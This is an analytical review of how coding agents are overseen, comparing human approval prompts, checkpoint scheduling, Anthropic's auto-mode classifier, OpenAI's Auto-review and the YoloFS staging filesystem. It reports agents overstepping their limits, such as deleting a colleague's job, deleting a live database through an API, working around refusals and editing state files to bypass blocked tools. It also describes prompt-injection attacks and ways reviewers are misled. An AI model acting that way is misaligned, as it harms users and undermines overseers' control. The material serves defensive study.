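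Some systems also learn from past answers. Wang and colleagues cite a system that predicted users' approval decisions with 85.1% accuracy and suggest that such predictions could help users draft policies. Salerno and colleagues warn against reading too much into past approvals, because their interviewees often clicked through familiar prompts when tired or close to a deadline. A system trained on those approvals would learn to approve the same things people approve when they are tired or rushed.

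### What a "no" stops

A refusal usually covers one tool call. The harness reports the refusal to the model, which then looks for another way to finish the task. This is often what the user wants. For example, an agent denied access to a password file might find that it can run the tests without the password.

An earlier approval can also make a refusal ineffective. If a user has already allowed the agent to run scripts in a project and then refuses a command that deletes a folder, the agent can still delete the folder with a script, just as it could get around a denylist.

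One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees had a similar worry while debugging with Codex. After several refusals, the agent stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that it had worked around the refusals, and could not tell whether the new approach respected them. Salerno and colleagues recommend that products treat "do not read this password file" and "do not try anything that needs my password" as separate kinds of refusal. A harness can fairly easily enforce a ban on one file, but enforcing a ban on a whole approach requires recognising forms of it that nobody has listed, which brings back the problem of judging intent. If the user firmly objects, removing the agent's access is more reliable than refusing one request at a time.

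### Every step, the whole plan, or chosen checkpoints

Approving every step gives the person the most chances to intervene, but it can take longer than doing the work by hand. Wang and colleagues note that a request to refactor a login module can lead to dozens of approval prompts in Claude Code. Someone interviewed by Salerno and colleagues complained of having to click something every ten seconds.

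Approving a plan takes one decision, at a time when the user is already thinking about the task. It works well against misunderstandings, because a user who sees "delete old branches on the server" in the plan can correct the agent before it starts. But the agent writes the plan before it has seen everything, so the plan may not show which branches the agent will delete. The approved plan is also only another instruction unless the harness compares later actions with it, as MiniScope does when it blocks calls outside the granted scopes.

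Checkpoints fall between these two. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) worked out where to put them. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. The participants repeatedly checked the result, looked back through the steps for the first mistake, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the rest. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end.

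From this pattern Zhou and colleagues built a model of the time a task can be expected to take. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i* and will next check at step *j*. The chance that the agent makes no mistake in between is the product of its chances of getting each step right. At 90% per step, an agent completes ten steps without error only about 35% of the time. The expected time to finish from step *i* is

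T(i, j) = C + P(no error) × V(j) + Σ P(first error at m) × [D + F + R + V(m − 1)]

where the sum runs over each step *m* from *i* + 1 to *j*. C is the time the user needs to check the result at step *j*. D is the time to inspect the steps up to *m* and find the mistake, F the time to explain the correction, and R the time the agent needs to redo steps *m* to *j*. V(x) is the shortest expected time to finish from step *x* with the best choice of later checkpoints. Frequent checks add to C, and rare ones add to D and R. An algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the best balance.

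In one five-step example, the agent gets each of the first two steps right 70% of the time and each later step right 85–90% of the time, and every check, inspection and repeated step takes the same effort. Once the user has verified step 1, the best times to check again are after steps 2, 3 and 5.

Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that filled shopping carts, edited images and played a cooking game. The researchers scripted its mistakes from failures they saw in real agents. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the model's checkpoints and once with a single check at the end. Checkpoints cut the average time by 13.54%, from 265 to 229 seconds, and 39 people (81%) preferred them. Nearly all the gain came from tasks with early mistakes, which checkpoints shortened by about 29%. Checkpoints shortened tasks with mistakes in the middle by about 2%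 and lengthened tasks with late mistakes by 4.5%.

This is good evidence that a few well-placed checks are better than one at the end. It does not show that they are better than approving every step, which the participants never tried. The model also assumes that people notice a mistake when they check, but in 5 of the 40 trials with real agents they failed to identify one.

More importantly for safety, these checkpoints come after the agent has acted. A user who finds the wrong item in a shopping cart can have the agent replace it, but discovering that the agent has deleted a database does not restore it. Because the model is based only on time, it would schedule fewer checks as agents become more reliable, even if a rare mistake could still be disastrous. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions require a check for high-stakes actions however accurate the agent seems. That check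 has to come before any action that can't be undone.

### What practitioners allow and refuse

Salerno and colleagues' study is the most direct account of how people who use coding agents at work make these decisions. They interviewed 18 practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions.

Almost everyone (98.1%) was more willing to allow a read-only action, and large majorities were more willing when the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2%) or when its access had clear bounds (81.3%). Limits and prompts therefore complement each other, because a person can approve an action more easily when a mistake would do less damage.

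About 62% of practitioners said they would never let an agent have sensitive data, 59% ruled out email or other personal information, and 56% ruled out administrator rights. A deny rule or a narrower role would serve these people better than a prompt, because if their answer is always no, a prompt only adds the chance that they carelessly approve a request.

Some 69% of respondents were less likely to allow an agent to delete files, but only 23% said they never would. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the computer's C drive, asks the agent for the reason for a deletion and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete the item by hand. The interviewee also keeps backups so that mistakes are recoverable. These answers fit the claim that deletion is sometimes right and sometimes disastrous, and that people want to see the details of each case before they decide.

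Practitioners considered both the type of action and whether it fitted the task. About two thirds were less likely to approve a request that did not match what they had asked for, and 64% looked more closely at unexpected requests. A fixed access rule does not take the task into account.

Under half of the volunteers said they read requests carefully, about a third said they skimmed them, and a fifth said they approved by default. Their attention also depended on things unrelated to the action. A third had become less careful over time, and one interviewee described hardly reviewing anything when a delivery was due in three hours. Even so, 22% refused to give blanket permission and wanted a prompt every time. All these figures are self-reported, and the volunteers probably overstated how careful they are.

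### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use (European Commission, *Article 14*, current version). The people in charge must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, watch for faults and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse that output, and to halt the system safely with a stop button or similar control. The law also calls for them to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a system produces.

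Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each action. Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and setting, so monitoring and a way to intervene might be enough for some agents. But when a system identifies people remotely from biometric data such as their faces, two qualified people must separately confirm an identification before the organisation using the system acts on it, with possible exceptions for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum.

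The article does not apply to most everyday agents. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as sorting job applications, scoring exams, deciding who gets a loan and controlling safety in critical infrastructure. The article could apply to an agent that ranks job applicants, but ordinarily not to one that tidies a programmer's code branches.

The duties are not yet in force. An amending law postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include recruitment and credit scoring. For AI built into products that the safety laws listed in Annex I already regulate, they will apply from 2 August 2028.

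### Making prompts readable

Anthropic has pointed out that an approval prompt is little use to someone who cannot understand it, and that the typical Claude Cowork user would not recognise a `find` command that deletes files. Wang and colleagues reply that designers should improve the prompts before giving up on them. They point to browser warnings about unsafe websites, which most people ignored until designers simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default. Prompts for agents are harder to design, because almost everyone should leave an unsafe website, but whether to approve a deletion depends on the task.

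One remedy is to show the person a command's effect instead of its text. Office workers who can't read the `find` command could judge "delete 14 temporary files from the Contracts folder", especially if they could open the list of files. This is fairly easy for a tool that does one thing, such as sending a payment, because the harness has the amount and the recipient. It is harder for shell commands, whose text may not show their effects. If a build command steals a login key, a plain description could omit the theft, as the command's text does, and might reassure the user more than the command would.

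Salerno and colleagues also recommend that prompts show whether anyone can undo the action, and how. Requests with permanent effects could then carry a stronger warning or require another confirmation. To do this well, the harness needs more information than the type of action. A deleted file is easy to restore if version control holds a copy, but it may be lost if the agent created it an hour ago. An email cannot be recalled once it has reached a stranger.

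Yan's study tried a version of the first remedy with people who had no professional software background. Some of them set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four effects: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, which suggests that people want to judge most cases as they arise. But they let through more overreach, meaning actions beyond the user's request, than people who approved every action separately. The study compared whole permission systems, not plain wording against raw commands, so its results don't establish whether clearer prompts help. It does show that people can understand the categories well enough to set rules and still approve actions they never asked for.

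## The case for letting a second model decide

People in Yan's study could read every prompt and still approved many actions they had not asked for. Supporters of action classifiers agree that actions have to be checked against the request, but they doubt that the check should fall to a person who has already answered fifty prompts that day and wants to get on with the work.

A classifier reviews the 300th command in a session as closely as the first. It can also compare a command with everything the user has typed, or with a script the agent wrote an hour earlier. A person looking at a single prompt may well have forgotten these details. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 1,053 paid testers caught 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, while the company's classifier blocked 89%.

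Yan provides a smaller piece of evidence for the same view. For one group of participants, a model sorted the agent's 18 actions beforehand. It let eight run and referred ten to the person, including all seven that went beyond the task. Participants answered 308 prompts about these seven actions and approved 142 (46%). If the model had blocked all ten instead of asking, none of the seven would have run, but three of the eleven legitimate actions would also have been blocked. The model sorted actions from only one scripted day, so the result is more an example of the approach than a measure of how well it works.

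### What runs without review

Claude Code's version of this safeguard is called auto mode. When the agent requests a tool call, Claude Code first applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules. Auto mode suspends very broad allow rules, such as one that permits any Python command, because they would let the agent run almost anything without review. These rules take effect again when the user leaves auto mode.

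Claude Code then lets through calls that only read and edits to most files in the project folder. Anthropic exempts these edits because checking them would slow ordinary coding and the user can review them later through version control. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests, calls to outside services, changes elsewhere on the machine and tasks the agent hands to sub-agents.

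### The two stages

The classifier is a language model. It was Claude Sonnet 4.6 at launch and is now Sonnet 5 by default. In the first stage, it gives a one-word verdict without reasoning and is instructed to block when in doubt. Most calls pass and run immediately.

If the first stage flags a call, the model receives the same material again, but with a final instruction to reason carefully before deciding. This second stage can overturn the block. Because only the last instruction changes, the system can reuse most of the computation from the first stage.

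In both stages, the model's instructions are to assess what an action would do, however harmless the command looks. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model has to assess the script. It first checks the action against a list of block rules, which cover actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation, weakening security and skipping a review. Then it checks for exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. Anything the agent chose on its own counts as unauthorised. A user who asks "can we fix this?" has not yet given the agent permission to make the fix.

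In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user told an agent to "cancel my job". The agent looked up the jobs running on a shared cluster of computers, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode's rules block this, because the job might have belonged to a colleague.

Other companies have adopted the design. Qwen Code, a coding agent from Alibaba, has a fast first stage and a reasoning second stage, according to its documentation page *Auto Mode*.

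### What the classifier reads

The classifier receives the user's messages, the project's instruction file and most of the agent's tool calls. Claude Code removes the agent's explanations and tool results.

Anthropic removes the explanations because an agent could use them to talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by writing that the user had implicitly approved a deletion. It removes the results because prompt injections arrive in them. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to post a file of passwords to an outside address, and the agent might try to follow it. The classifier never reads the page, so the page can't mislead it. It does receive the command to post the passwords, along with the user's messages, which contain no such request.

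This deprives the classifier of some useful information. In the cluster case, it cannot determine whether the agent found the job's number in a list or made it up. But when Anthropic included the agent's text and the tool results, the classifier got worse at handling overreach. When Anthropic supplied only the tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

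Claude Code now gathers some of the missing facts itself. Before running a command that could discard unsaved work in a Git project, it checks whether any exists and passes the answer to the classifier. It also checks whether an upload's destination is public or private, since an upload that is routine to a private destination can be a leak to a public one.

A separate program scans tool results before the agent reads them and adds a warning to anything that resembles an attack. A planted instruction succeeds only if the agent follows it despite any warning and the classifier accepts the resulting action as something the user wanted.

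Sub-agents need extra checks because the main agent's task appears where a user's message normally would, so anything in it looks authorised. The classifier reviews the task before the sub-agent starts, each action along the way, and the whole of the work at the end. If that final review finds a problem, the main agent still receives the sub-agent's report, with a security warning at the top.

### After a block

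A block does not normally interrupt the user. The agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without trying to get around the block. A mistaken block therefore usually leads to one retry, whereas a confirmation prompt might leave a long task waiting all night.

An agent that keeps trying to get the same result could eventually find a way that the classifier allows. Claude Code therefore pauses auto mode after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session and goes back to asking the person. Users cannot change these thresholds. If the person approves the action, auto mode resumes. In an automated run with nobody to ask, the action fails and the agent carries on with the rest of the task.

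Claude Code also blocks the action if the classifier's answer is missing or unreadable, so it fails closed in those cases, as a well-designed allowlist does.

### The error rates from March 2026

Anthropic tested the classifier on three sets of actions before releasing it. The table gives the errors for the first stage alone and for both stages together, as the product runs them.

| Actions tested | Number | Error | First stage alone | Both stages |
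|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Real overreaching actions | 52 | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| Synthetic data leaks | 1,000 | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes auto mode practical, since people would soon go back to bypass mode if it blocked one harmless call in twelve. But the second stage also more than doubles the misses, because some of the blocks it overturns were correct.

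Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number", and it is the most relevant of the three because it comes from actions Claude had really tried to take. It is also the least certain, since with a sample of 52 the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The company collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample excludes overreach that nobody noticed.

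How good 17% is depends on what the user would otherwise do. Anthropic describes auto mode as a large improvement for people who run Claude Code with no checks, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reads every prompt.

### Why most misses concern consent

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the deletion or the overwriting of shared history as dangerous, but then wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR", a set of proposed code changes, and the classifier accepted this as permission to overwrite the history, which the user hadn't mentioned. In other cases the user had approved a similar action earlier.

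The text of a command is usually enough to show whether it is dangerous, but whether the user consented to it depends on what they meant by a short message typed before they knew what the agent would propose. As Wang and colleagues pointed out, a model cannot find information the user never supplied. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

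*Ajar* (2026), a study of how much access different defences leave open to an agent, shows how heavily auto mode relies on the user's words. The researchers put instructions in the system prompt, the background text a developer writes, to make Claude propose particular tool calls. When they moved the same instructions into the user's message, auto mode allowed every call. Much of this is intended, since a user who asks for something has normally authorised it. But it is a weakness when the user has pasted in a stranger's text, as the employee did in Anthropic's exercise with the emailed prompt.

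Under the current rules, a user who wants to lift a block has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. "You can force-push" is not enough to let the agent overwrite shared history, because it leaves out the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A user can also set a boundary in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", and the classifier then blocks matching actions. That boundary can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long session, so Anthropic recommends a deny rule for anything that must never run.

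Auto mode may also make consent harder to establish because, according to Anthropic, it nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. A user who would have answered "only the local branches" may never be asked.

### The tests Anthropic published in August

Anthropic published more evidence in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default for many customers. Two outside companies did some of the testing, but Anthropic commissioned the work, chose what to report and had a product decision to defend.

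Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. It gave Anthropic a set of attacks that had succeeded, and Anthropic strengthened the classifier, mainly by giving it more context about the project it was protecting. Apollo then retested it, using a second set that Anthropic had no access to. The classifier caught about half of the attacks it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Across both sets, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12% to 7%.

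The results on the held-out attacks are good evidence that the improvement was general. The 7% figure slightly overstates the improvement, because it includes attacks Anthropic had studied. It is also a poor guide to everyday use, because Apollo designed the attacks to find weak points and they were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted. A classifier can also catch more attacks by blocking more actions of every kind, and Anthropic's announcement doesn't include an updated rate for harmless actions blocked.

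Trajectory Labs tested several models against prompt injection, using 72 scenarios that Anthropic had not seen and running each one ten times on each model. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. The success rate was 5.83% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with OpenAI's automatic reviewer switched on.

Zero successes is an excellent result for the whole system, but very little of it is due to the classifier. With no safeguards beyond the models themselves, only 0.09% of attempts against the latest Claude models succeeded, or about one in 1,100, so there was almost nothing left for auto mode to stop. A safeguard had more room to help with Codex, where the success rate was 19.03% with full access and 5.83% with the automatic reviewer. However, the reviewed setting also keeps Codex's sandbox, which full access removes, so the reviewer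 may not account for the whole difference.

Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. An attacker who adapts to the current models might do better, as the Gray Swan results for Opus 4.7 suggest. The comparison with Codex is also dated, because OpenAI had released a new version of its reviewer by the time Anthropic published.

The third piece of evidence comes from ordinary use. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review, using only accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored the harm in each session from 0 to 10 and separately scored how clearly the user had asked for it. A harm score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a live database. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained harm scored 7 or higher that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with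 2.4% of those in auto mode. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This is the only August comparison that involves real harm in real work, and a gap of that size deserves some weight. But nobody assigned users to a mode. People who had switched to auto mode by June may have been more experienced, or may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more minor incidents in auto mode, the share with serious harm would be lower there even if auto mode prevented nothing. Anthropic did not publish the number of sessions in each group, so it is hard to judge how reliable the difference is.

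### AmPermBench: what happens when the request is vague

An independent test produced a much worse result. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 requests in which the user's aim was clear but the scope or risk was not. The requests covered four kinds of maintenance work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and removing old build files. Two of these match cases from Anthropic's incident log. The benchmark, AmPermBench, varied how precisely each request named its target, how much else the action could affect and how risky it was.

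To carry out the requests, Claude took 253 actions that changed something. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a Claude Opus model labelled each action as within or beyond what the user had authorised, and people checked the labels. Auto mode let 115 of the 142 unauthorised actions run, a miss rate of 81%.

The misses had two causes. In 51 of the 115, the agent had edited a file in the project folder, and auto mode sends few such edits to the classifier. This happened most when the agent was removing build files, where auto mode missed 92.9% of the dangerous actions. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, the agent got the same effect by editing the files that recorded the system's state. Anthropic exempts edits because version control can reverse them, but that does not help if another system acts on the edited file before anyone reviews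 the change.

The other 64 misses were actions the classifier reviewed and allowed. It blocked 27 of the 91 dangerous actions it received, or 30%, and 22 of the 69 harmless ones, or 32%. On these requests, it was no better than chance at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones.

Ji and colleagues say their result does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the workload is fundamentally different. They wrote every request to be ambiguous, and most real requests are probably clearer. Because of that ambiguity, reasonable people could also disagree with some of the labels. The test dates from April 2026, and Anthropic has since changed both the model and the information it receives. Even so, the result fits Anthropic's own account of the classifier's misses. The classifier does worst when it has to work out how much the user agreed to, which the user already knows and could answer in a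 confirmation prompt.

### Codex's reviewer at the edge of the sandbox

OpenAI gives its second model a smaller job in Codex, where an agent called Auto-review decides in the user's place when an action has to cross the sandbox's boundary. OpenAI's *Auto-review* explains that only the reviewer changes and the file and network limits stay the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. The other 720 would each have interrupted someone under manual approval. Auto-review approved 713 of them and refused seven. The agent found a safer way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

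The reviewer takes the user's intent into account, so it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly requested. OpenAI separates the review from the main agent because an agent under pressure to finish a task may treat the need for approval as an obstacle. If the reviewer refuses repeatedly, Codex stops the run.

In OpenAI's tests on synthetic cases, Auto-review refused 90.3% of overreaching actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. When the researchers added attacks that deleted or tampered with data, the refusal rate for prompt injections fell to 90.2%, though they thought many of the extra misses were too minor to matter. These rates are not comparable with Anthropic's 17% miss rate, which Anthropic measured on real overreach. OpenAI also reports that Auto-review approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests to leave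 the sandbox that people had approved. This shows that Auto-review seldom blocks requests people would allow, but it doesn't show that every approval was wise.

Trębacz and colleagues report that their testers found ways to mislead the reviewer into approving commands, and they do not expect a system of this kind ever to provide firm guarantees. They also say that it does not protect against a model that deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could write a request that looks harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review does not check its actions.

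### The objection that a classifier only makes harm less likely

Many security engineers object to the whole approach because a model's decisions can vary. When auto mode launched, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he remained unconvinced by AI-based protections against prompt injection because they are "non-deterministic by nature". A classifier may block an action today and allow a slightly different version tomorrow, whereas a database that rejects a deletion will reject it every time.

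Small error rates also add up over many attempts. Suppose the classifier catches 83% of overreaching actions, as in Anthropic's test, and an agent attempts ten of them over a year. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one gets through is about 84%. That risk may be acceptable for a messy project folder, but it is unacceptable for a company's only copy of its customer records.

By August, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He still wanted more independent confirmation, and described an attack that he thought no classifier could stop. In this attack, an outside software package includes ordinary-looking setup instructions that lead the agent to install a second package, which steals data. Each command looks like routine development work, and the classifier has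 never seen the code that does the harm. Willison therefore favored looking for practical ways to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

Anthropic's reply on the worst cases is the hard denial, which means the classifier is meant never to approve certain actions, such as sending code or secrets to an outside party, even if the user asks for them. To take those actions, the user must leave auto mode or run the command by hand. Organisations can add their own rules. Misjudging the user's consent no longer matters for these actions, because consent can't unlock them. The safeguard can still fail, because a model has to recognise that an action is forbidden, and Willison's second package could get past it for that reason.

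Claude Code applies the harness's deny rules before consulting the classifier, and according to Anthropic, neither the user nor the classifier can override a deny rule that an administrator has set. By contrast, an exception added by one developer can cancel one of the classifier's softer block rules, even if the organisation added it. Like any denylist, though, deny rules block only what someone thought to list.

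The more complete reply is to run the classifier together with a sandbox. In Anthropic's terms, the classifier lowers the chance of a failure and the sandbox limits the damage. The sandbox still allows some harmful actions, such as ruining the project itself, which the classifier has a good chance of stopping.

Codex combines a second model with a sandbox by design. In Claude Code the sandbox is off by default, so users get only the classifier unless they turn the sandbox on. At launch, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) still recommended using auto mode in isolated environments.

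### Who now has auto mode by default

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for Team plan customers on 24 March 2026 and made it generally available on 10 July. On 14 August it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Customers on the Enterprise plan, and those using Claude through Anthropic's API or another company's cloud, still had to turn it on.

That distinction no longer exists. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor start in auto mode on every plan and through every provider. That version was out by late September, according to Aleinikov's *Claude Code Modes Compared* (2026). But organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for American health-privacy law start in manual mode, as do automated runs and sessions with older models that auto mode does not support. Users and administrators can also choose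 a different default. In October Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its other Claude apps for Pro, Max and Team customers.

The change of default matters because it affects people who never chose between a classifier and their own judgement. In March, Anthropic described auto mode as an alternative for users who would otherwise skip approvals, and warned that it did not replace careful human review on high-stakes systems. In August it gave much the same advice, telling users to review Claude's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems that customers depend on.

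The classifier blocks production deployments by default, but a user's message can count as approval for one. A team that wants a person to review every deployment can write an ask rule for its deployment command, and the classifier cannot answer the resulting prompt.

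## The case for letting the agent work on a copy

Prompts and classifiers both require a person or a model to judge an action before it happens. That is difficult when a routine build command might delete half a project. If the agent works on a copy, it can run the command before anyone has to judge it. The agent and the user can then look at what the command did, and throw the copy away if the result is bad.

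Supporters of letting the agent work on a copy think it removes much of the dispute between limits and prompts. The agent can act freely because nothing it does in the copy is final, and the user sees the results before making a single decision at the end. Using a copy could prevent many permanent losses. In Zhong and colleagues' collection of public reports, 40% of the cases with a known outcome were unrecoverable, though some of those were leaks, which a copy cannot reverse.

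### How YoloFS keeps changes apart

YoloFS, which Zhong and colleagues presented at the operating-systems conference SOSP in 2026, sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary filesystem. The agent sees files in their usual places, but its changes are stored separately, which the researchers call staging.

When the agent first writes to an existing file, YoloFS copies the file into a separate store and changes only the copy. For each path the agent has changed, YoloFS also records whether the agent should see a stored copy, an original file or nothing. If the agent deletes `notes.txt`, YoloFS marks that path as empty, so the file disappears from the agent's view but stays on the disk.

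YoloFS logs every change to this map in a journal. After each command, it adds a marker that serves as a snapshot and puts later edits in new copies so that the older versions survive. It then shows the agent which files the command created, changed or deleted. If the agent decides the command was a mistake, it can return to an earlier snapshot, and YoloFS rebuilds the old map from the journal. The abandoned steps stay in the journal, so the agent can restore them if it should not have gone back, and the user can see what went wrong.

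At the end of the session, the user reviews the net changes and commits them to the real disk, discards them or leaves them for later. The agent cannot commit its own work.

### Why it still asks before some reads

Staging can undo a deletion, but it can't undo an agent or a malicious program reading a password. YoloFS therefore prompts the user before it allows certain reads. Zhong and colleagues call this progressive permission, because the user builds up the rules as the agent works instead of writing them all beforehand.

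When a command touches a path that no rule covers, YoloFS pauses the program and shows the user the path, the operation and the program's name. The user can allow or deny that one access, or make the answer a lasting rule. If nobody answers in time, YoloFS denies the access. Rules apply to a path no matter which command touches it, so the agent can't get around them by rewording the command, as it can with a command denylist.

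The YoloFS paper illustrates the whole design with the malicious build described earlier. The agent starts the build without a prompt. When the dependency's script tries to read the user's login key, YoloFS stops it and asks the user, who now sees a request for a key instead of an ordinary build command and refuses. The script also changes the command-line settings, but only in the staged copy. When the command ends, the agent sees the refused read and the unexpected change, returns to the snapshot from before the build, and tries a different dependency.

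This is a hypothetical case, and it depends on the user saying no. YoloFS also does not control the network, so a script can send out anything it can read. In the researchers' tests, the agent could read files inside the project without permission, so a password stored there would need its own rule.

### What the tests found

Zhong and colleagues first tested whether an agent would notice hidden damage from a command. They wrote 11 tasks in which a routine command, such as a code formatter or an installer, also deleted or overwrote files. In some tasks the damage came from a script the agent could read, and in others from a compiled program. A second set had 112 routine tasks, each of which required one simple operation, such as copying or deleting a file, inside or outside the project.

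| Setup | Outcome on the 11 tasks with hidden damage | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | Agent reversed 8; 3 left for the user's review | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | Asked the user in all 11 | 100% | 0.4 |
| GitHub's Copilot | Damage in 10; asked the user in 1 | 96% | 1.3 |
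| Google's Gemini | Damage in 9; failed to run the command in 2 | 75% | 2.2 |

The eight corrections are impressive because nobody had told the agent to look for damage. In one task, it saw that a code style checker had deleted two files, decided this was unusual, and undid the deletion. In the other three tasks, the damage looked like part of the job. For instance, a deployment script copied the source code to a new folder and then deleted the original, which the agent took for normal behaviour. YoloFS still held these changes back, but the test included no person who might have rejected them.

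The projects were also tiny, at 10 to 41 lines of code, so two missing files stood out. An agent would have more trouble spotting them among several hundred legitimate changes. The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, is no longer current, and a newer one might do better.

On the routine tasks, a script answered every prompt by choosing "allow" and, where possible, "don't ask again". YoloFS needed less than half as many interactions as Claude Code alone, mostly because it needed none inside the project. Codex, which has a sandbox that prompts the user at its boundary, needed equally few, but it used more tool calls because it often ran a command twice, first inside the sandbox and then outside. The interaction count excludes the final review, which is the main task YoloFS leaves to the user.

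Working on a copy need not slow the agent much. YoloFS read and wrote large files within 2% of the speed of Linux's ordinary filesystem. In a test of repeatedly editing and building the Linux kernel, it added only 3.5 seconds, the time it took to commit more than 100,000 files at the end.

### Simpler ways to undo an agent's work

Claude Code has a built-in undo that saves the state of edited files before each of the user's messages. It covers only edits made with the agent's file tools. According to Anthropic, it cannot restore a file that a shell command changed or deleted, and it misses most edits by sub-agents. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) reports that the coding agent OpenDev also takes a hidden Git snapshot at every step that changes files, so that changes made by shell commands can be undone.

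Ordinary version control protects whatever the programmer has committed. It misses files outside the project and those the programmer has told Git to ignore, which often include secrets and large data files. Git also keeps its history in a folder that the agent can usually delete. Copying the history to a server protects it only if the agent doesn't have permission to overwrite the copy.

A pull request works much like staging for a whole team. One person proposes code changes, and another reviews them before they join the main version. According to Microsoft's *Security, risks, and limitations of the Copilot Cloud Agent*, the Copilot agent can upload only to its own branches. If a project requires approvals, GitHub does not count one from the person who asked for the work, so a second person must review it.

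But checking a proposal often means running it. GitHub's automated tests may have access to passwords and to the project, so by default GitHub runs them only after a person approves. This slows the agent down, and in March 2026 GitHub began letting administrators skip the approval (*Optionally skip approval for Copilot coding agent Actions workflows*, 2026). GitHub warns that unreviewed code may then gain write access or reach secrets.

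A service that the user doesn't run can still offer undo by delaying deletions. Railway, which hosts software and databases, waits 48 hours before carrying out a deletion and lets the customer cancel it before then. At first the delay applied to deletions made on Railway's website but not to those made through its API, and an agent used the API to delete a customer's live database. Railway then extended the delay to the API (*Changelog #0288*, 2026). The delay helps only if someone notices the deletion in time, and it doesn't cover every way of destroying data. An agent could still empty all of a database's tables without deleting the database.

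Backups cover that case, provided the agent can't delete them too. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the deletion in the Railway incident also made the customer's backups look unavailable. Railway recovered the data and now delays the deletion of backups as well. It also keeps separate disaster backups at another site. A backup is safest when it is stored somewhere the agent's credentials can't access. Even then, the user loses whatever changed after the last backup, and restoring a live service takes time.

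### When undoing causes damage of its own

Restoring everything to an earlier state can erase work someone else has done since. Waghmare and Sufi tested this in *Can You Undo It?* (2026) by having an agent edit a file, adding a later edit by another writer, and then undoing the agent's change. Restoring the whole file from a saved copy erased the later edit every time. Merging the versions preserved it when the two edits were in different paragraphs. When they were on the same line, the merge program left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

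Undoing an agent's change in a database or in version control can also undo other people's later work. When Waghmare and Sufi reversed an agent's creation of a table by deleting the table, they also deleted a row that someone had since added. The database then matched its state before the agent started, so a check that only compared the two states would have reported success. In Git, a command to remove the latest commit removed a colleague's newer commit and left the agent's in place. A staged copy avoids much of this because nobody else builds on the agent's changes before the user commits them. But the longer the agent works separately, the more likely its changes are to conflict with other people's.

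### Messages, payments and leaks

Waghmare and Sufi set three conditions for truly undoing an action. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state, the agent or its user must have the right to restore it, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. An email fails the last condition as soon as somebody reads it. A refund is a second transaction that offsets the original payment, and it may cost money or require the other party's consent. Changing a leaked password prevents further use of it but doesn't recover anything a thief has already taken.

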